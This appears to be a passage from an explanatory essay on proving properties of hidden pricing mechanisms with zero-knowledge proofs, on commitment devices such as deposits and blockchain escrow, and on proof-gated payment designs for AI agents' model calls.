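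The fourth requirement describes how the work grows but ignores constant factors, which can be large in practice, as they are for inference proofs. Canetti and colleagues say their simple pricing examples could run on a smartwatch, but this doesn't apply to every mechanism the theorem covers.

The seller must also have a mathematical proof that its mechanism has the claimed properties. That is realistic for a pricing formula. But a seller that used a language model to set prices during a conversation probably couldn't prove that honesty was the buyer's best policy, because it is hard to prove how such a model will behave on every input.

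The method also works for other properties and for contracts. Suppose a firm pays an agent a hidden share of the revenue left after the firm's costs. If revenue is €1,000 and the agent gets €160, the agent can't tell whether it received 20% after costs of €200 or 40% after costs of €600. The firm can still prove that it calculated the payment from the contract it committed to, and that the contract made effort worthwhile for the agent.

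Regulators might use such proofs too. Canetti and colleagues mention a claim in an antitrust case that Google adjusted the reserve prices in its advertising auctions. A company could prove that its auction follows a regulation without exposing trade secrets, but only if someone can state the regulation precisely. A regulator concerned with the spirit of a law might still have to read the auction's rules.

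### What outcomes reveal

The protocol hides no more than a trustworthy lawyer would, so outcomes can still reveal a lot about the hidden rules. Canetti and colleagues mention a family of mechanisms that weight participants differently, in which a single outcome and the participants' reports are enough to recover every weight.

Repeated sales reveal more. If the price stays at €60, a buyer can narrow it down with a series of reports, much as the supplier could narrow down the valve buyer's limit. Random payments only slow the buyer's progress. After 100 sales, a buyer that had paid €80 in 74 of them would estimate the average price at about €59.

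The buyer's report isn't secret either. In the valve negotiation, the buyer would have to tell the supplier its limit of €95,000. That would be safe in a single sale with the price already fixed, but the supplier could remember the limit and set a higher price next time. Incentive compatibility in one sale therefore doesn't guarantee that honest reporting is the buyer's best strategy over a series of sales.

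Other cryptographic protocols hide the bids instead of the rules, and Danish farmers have used one to trade allowances for growing sugar beet. According to Canetti and colleagues, such protocols give participants more possible moves, which can weaken the incentive to be honest. An earlier version of their paper hid both the bids and the rules, but had the same drawback.

### Can non-experts rely on the check?

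Most people can't check a zero-knowledge proof themselves, so Canetti and colleagues suggest they trust it the way they trust the encryption behind the lock symbol in a web browser, which they can't check either. A reputable organisation would write the checking software, independent experts would audit it, and a symbol would appear when the proof was valid. Unlike Goethe's lawyer, the organisation would never see the secret price. Each participant would need to trust only its own software, because the guarantees hold whatever software the other side runs.

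This seems a reasonable way to handle the mathematics, although the software could contain the kinds of bugs found in other proof systems. Users would also have to understand what the symbol means, and that it doesn't indicate a fair price.

People may not need to see the rules to behave honestly. In a 2018 experiment that Canetti and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to report truthfully when the researchers told them only that honesty was their best policy than when the researchers also explained the mechanism. Those participants relied on advice, though, not a cryptographic check. A software agent can run the check directly, but its developer still has to make it act on the result.

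### Catching a cheat doesn't compensate the buyer

Suppose the buyer reports €70 and the seller, which committed to €60, demands €69. The seller can't supply a valid proof, so the buyer knows the seller is cheating but still doesn't have the part. The seller could also stop replying after it hears the report, which is harder to punish because it looks like a network failure. Canetti and colleagues require only that violations become known and therefore punishable, so someone else has to impose the punishment.

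*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several ways to make a promise binding, including reputation, contracts, special hardware and handing the decision to a trusted authority. Reputation works because anyone who breaks a promise loses future business. It is weaker for software agents, because their owners can easily replace an identity that has a bad reputation with a new one.

A deposit can deter a seller from cheating even without the prospect of future business. If a seller could gain €9,000 by charging €69 instead of €60 for each of 1,000 parts, a deposit larger than that gain would remove the temptation, provided the seller was certain to lose it for overcharging. But someone has to hold the deposit, and that person may be no more trustworthy than Goethe's lawyer.

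### Decentralised commitment devices

A blockchain, which is a shared record maintained by many computers, can hold the deposit instead. Those computers can also run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that researchers on cooperation between AI systems should study such arrangements. Much of that research assumes that agents can make binding promises or that a trustworthy mediator coordinates them. In practice, a mediator may take bribes or favour itself, and agents may refuse to show it their programs.

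Their evidence comes from blockchain markets, where automated traders have used these devices with millions to billions of dollars at stake. These markets show that programs can make binding deals with strangers, but also how the people who operate the devices can exploit them. For example, suppose a trader submits an order large enough to push a price from $100 to $103. Whoever decides the sequence of transactions can see the order first, buy just before it goes through and sell just after. This kind of profit is called maximal extractable value.

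An auctioneer can do something similar by adding a fake bid after seeing the real ones. In the auction with bids of €90 and €75, a fake bid of €89 would make the winner pay €89. The protocol for hidden mechanisms wouldn't expose this, because the auctioneer would be applying the committed rules correctly to a false bid. Bidders can make this harder by sending cryptographic commitments to their bids and opening them only after bidding has closed.

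Sun and colleagues distinguish devices that make cheating impossible, for instance by requiring a SNARK, from devices that detect and penalise it. Most real systems in 2023 used penalties because proofs required too much computation. Penalties fail when the possible gain is much larger than the fine, and Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which exploiting such an imbalance caused a $20 million loss.

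A binding promise can also be unfair. In earlier experiments, agents that learned to propose contracts could end up taking almost all the benefit of cooperation. An agent might therefore try to commit before anyone else, or block the others' messages so they can't commit.

This evidence supports testing agents in settings where cheating pays real money. It is weaker evidence that blockchains would help AI agents cooperate, because Sun and colleagues call for such experiments but didn't test any agents themselves. Several of them also work for organisations that develop or invest in blockchains.

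### Paying only for a proven model call

These devices suit payments between agents for online services, because a smart contract can control the money and check a proof. Coinbase introduced the x402 payment protocol in May 2025. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protocol handled more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months, or about 24 cents each. The paper points out that a provider can take the payment and withhold the result, or do the work and not get paid. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis, traces several kinds of bug to the fact that x402 checks a payment and carries it out in separate steps.

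Some agents already use escrow for these payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (2026) describes a marketplace whose shared escrow pays the provider on success, after deducting fees for the platform and an evaluator.

*Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, the August 2026 design that makes payment for a model call depend on a proof, works as follows:

1. The provider quotes a price and identifies the circuit it will run. The quote includes a cryptographic commitment to the client's input.
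2. The client signs a payment into escrow. The signature covers every detail of the request, so nobody can change one without making the signature invalid.
3. The provider sends the answer straight away and starts making the proof, which takes 2 to 22 seconds depending on the model.
4. A single transaction checks the proof, pays the provider and publishes the answer on the blockchain.
5. If no valid proof arrives by the deadline, the client can take its money back.

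According to a 1999 result, two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party, and here the smart contract takes that role. A provider can't collect the money while withholding the answer, because payment and publication happen together. The provider carries more of the risk, because if its proof fails or arrives late, the client gets a refund and keeps the answer it received at the start. Publishing the answer is also a problem for confidential work, for which the developer has designed an encrypted version.

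On a test network, opening the escrow and settling the payment cost about 1.8 cents per request, roughly 7.5% of the average x402 payment. Grouping eight proofs and funding several requests at once reduced the computation the network charged for by about 84%. With grouped proofs, opening the escrow cost more than checking the proofs, which limits the savings from making proofs cheaper to check.

Model size is a tighter limit. On ordinary hardware, the design can handle up to a few tens of millions of parameters, which is enough for a model that scores or classifies but far too few for a modern language model. The developer could replace the proof system with a faster one and keep the payment rules.

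The proof also identifies only a circuit, which may not be the model the provider advertises. If the model is public, outsiders can rebuild the circuit and confirm that it matches, and three have done so for one circuit. If the model is secret, they can confirm only that the checking program on the blockchain belongs to the stated circuit. Even this check matters, because the developer found that one of his checking programs came from an earlier version of the circuit than the one he had published.

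Li and colleagues use trusted hardware instead, so the model doesn't have to fit in a circuit. The client provides an incomplete signature for the payment that only a certain secret can complete. Anyone who sees the completed signature can work out the secret. If the secret is also the key to the encrypted result, the provider can't collect the money without giving the client the key. The hardware's attestation is the evidence that the provider did the work. The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds. Its security depends on nobody being able to extract the hardware's secrets, which the attacks on server processors have done.

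Other designs use proofs only for billing. In *TrustedARI* (2026), the client deposits the most it expects to pay, and its agent later proves the amount of usage stated in the service's authenticated reply. If the client deposited $1 and used 37 cents' worth, the contract pays the 37 cents and refunds the rest.

For the valve order, a smart contract could hold the buyer's €80,000 and a deposit from the supplier, and pay out according to the carrier's signed delivery record, but it couldn't make the supplier ship the valves. If another customer offered enough for them, the supplier might give up its deposit and sell to that customer, leaving the buyer with compensation but no valves.
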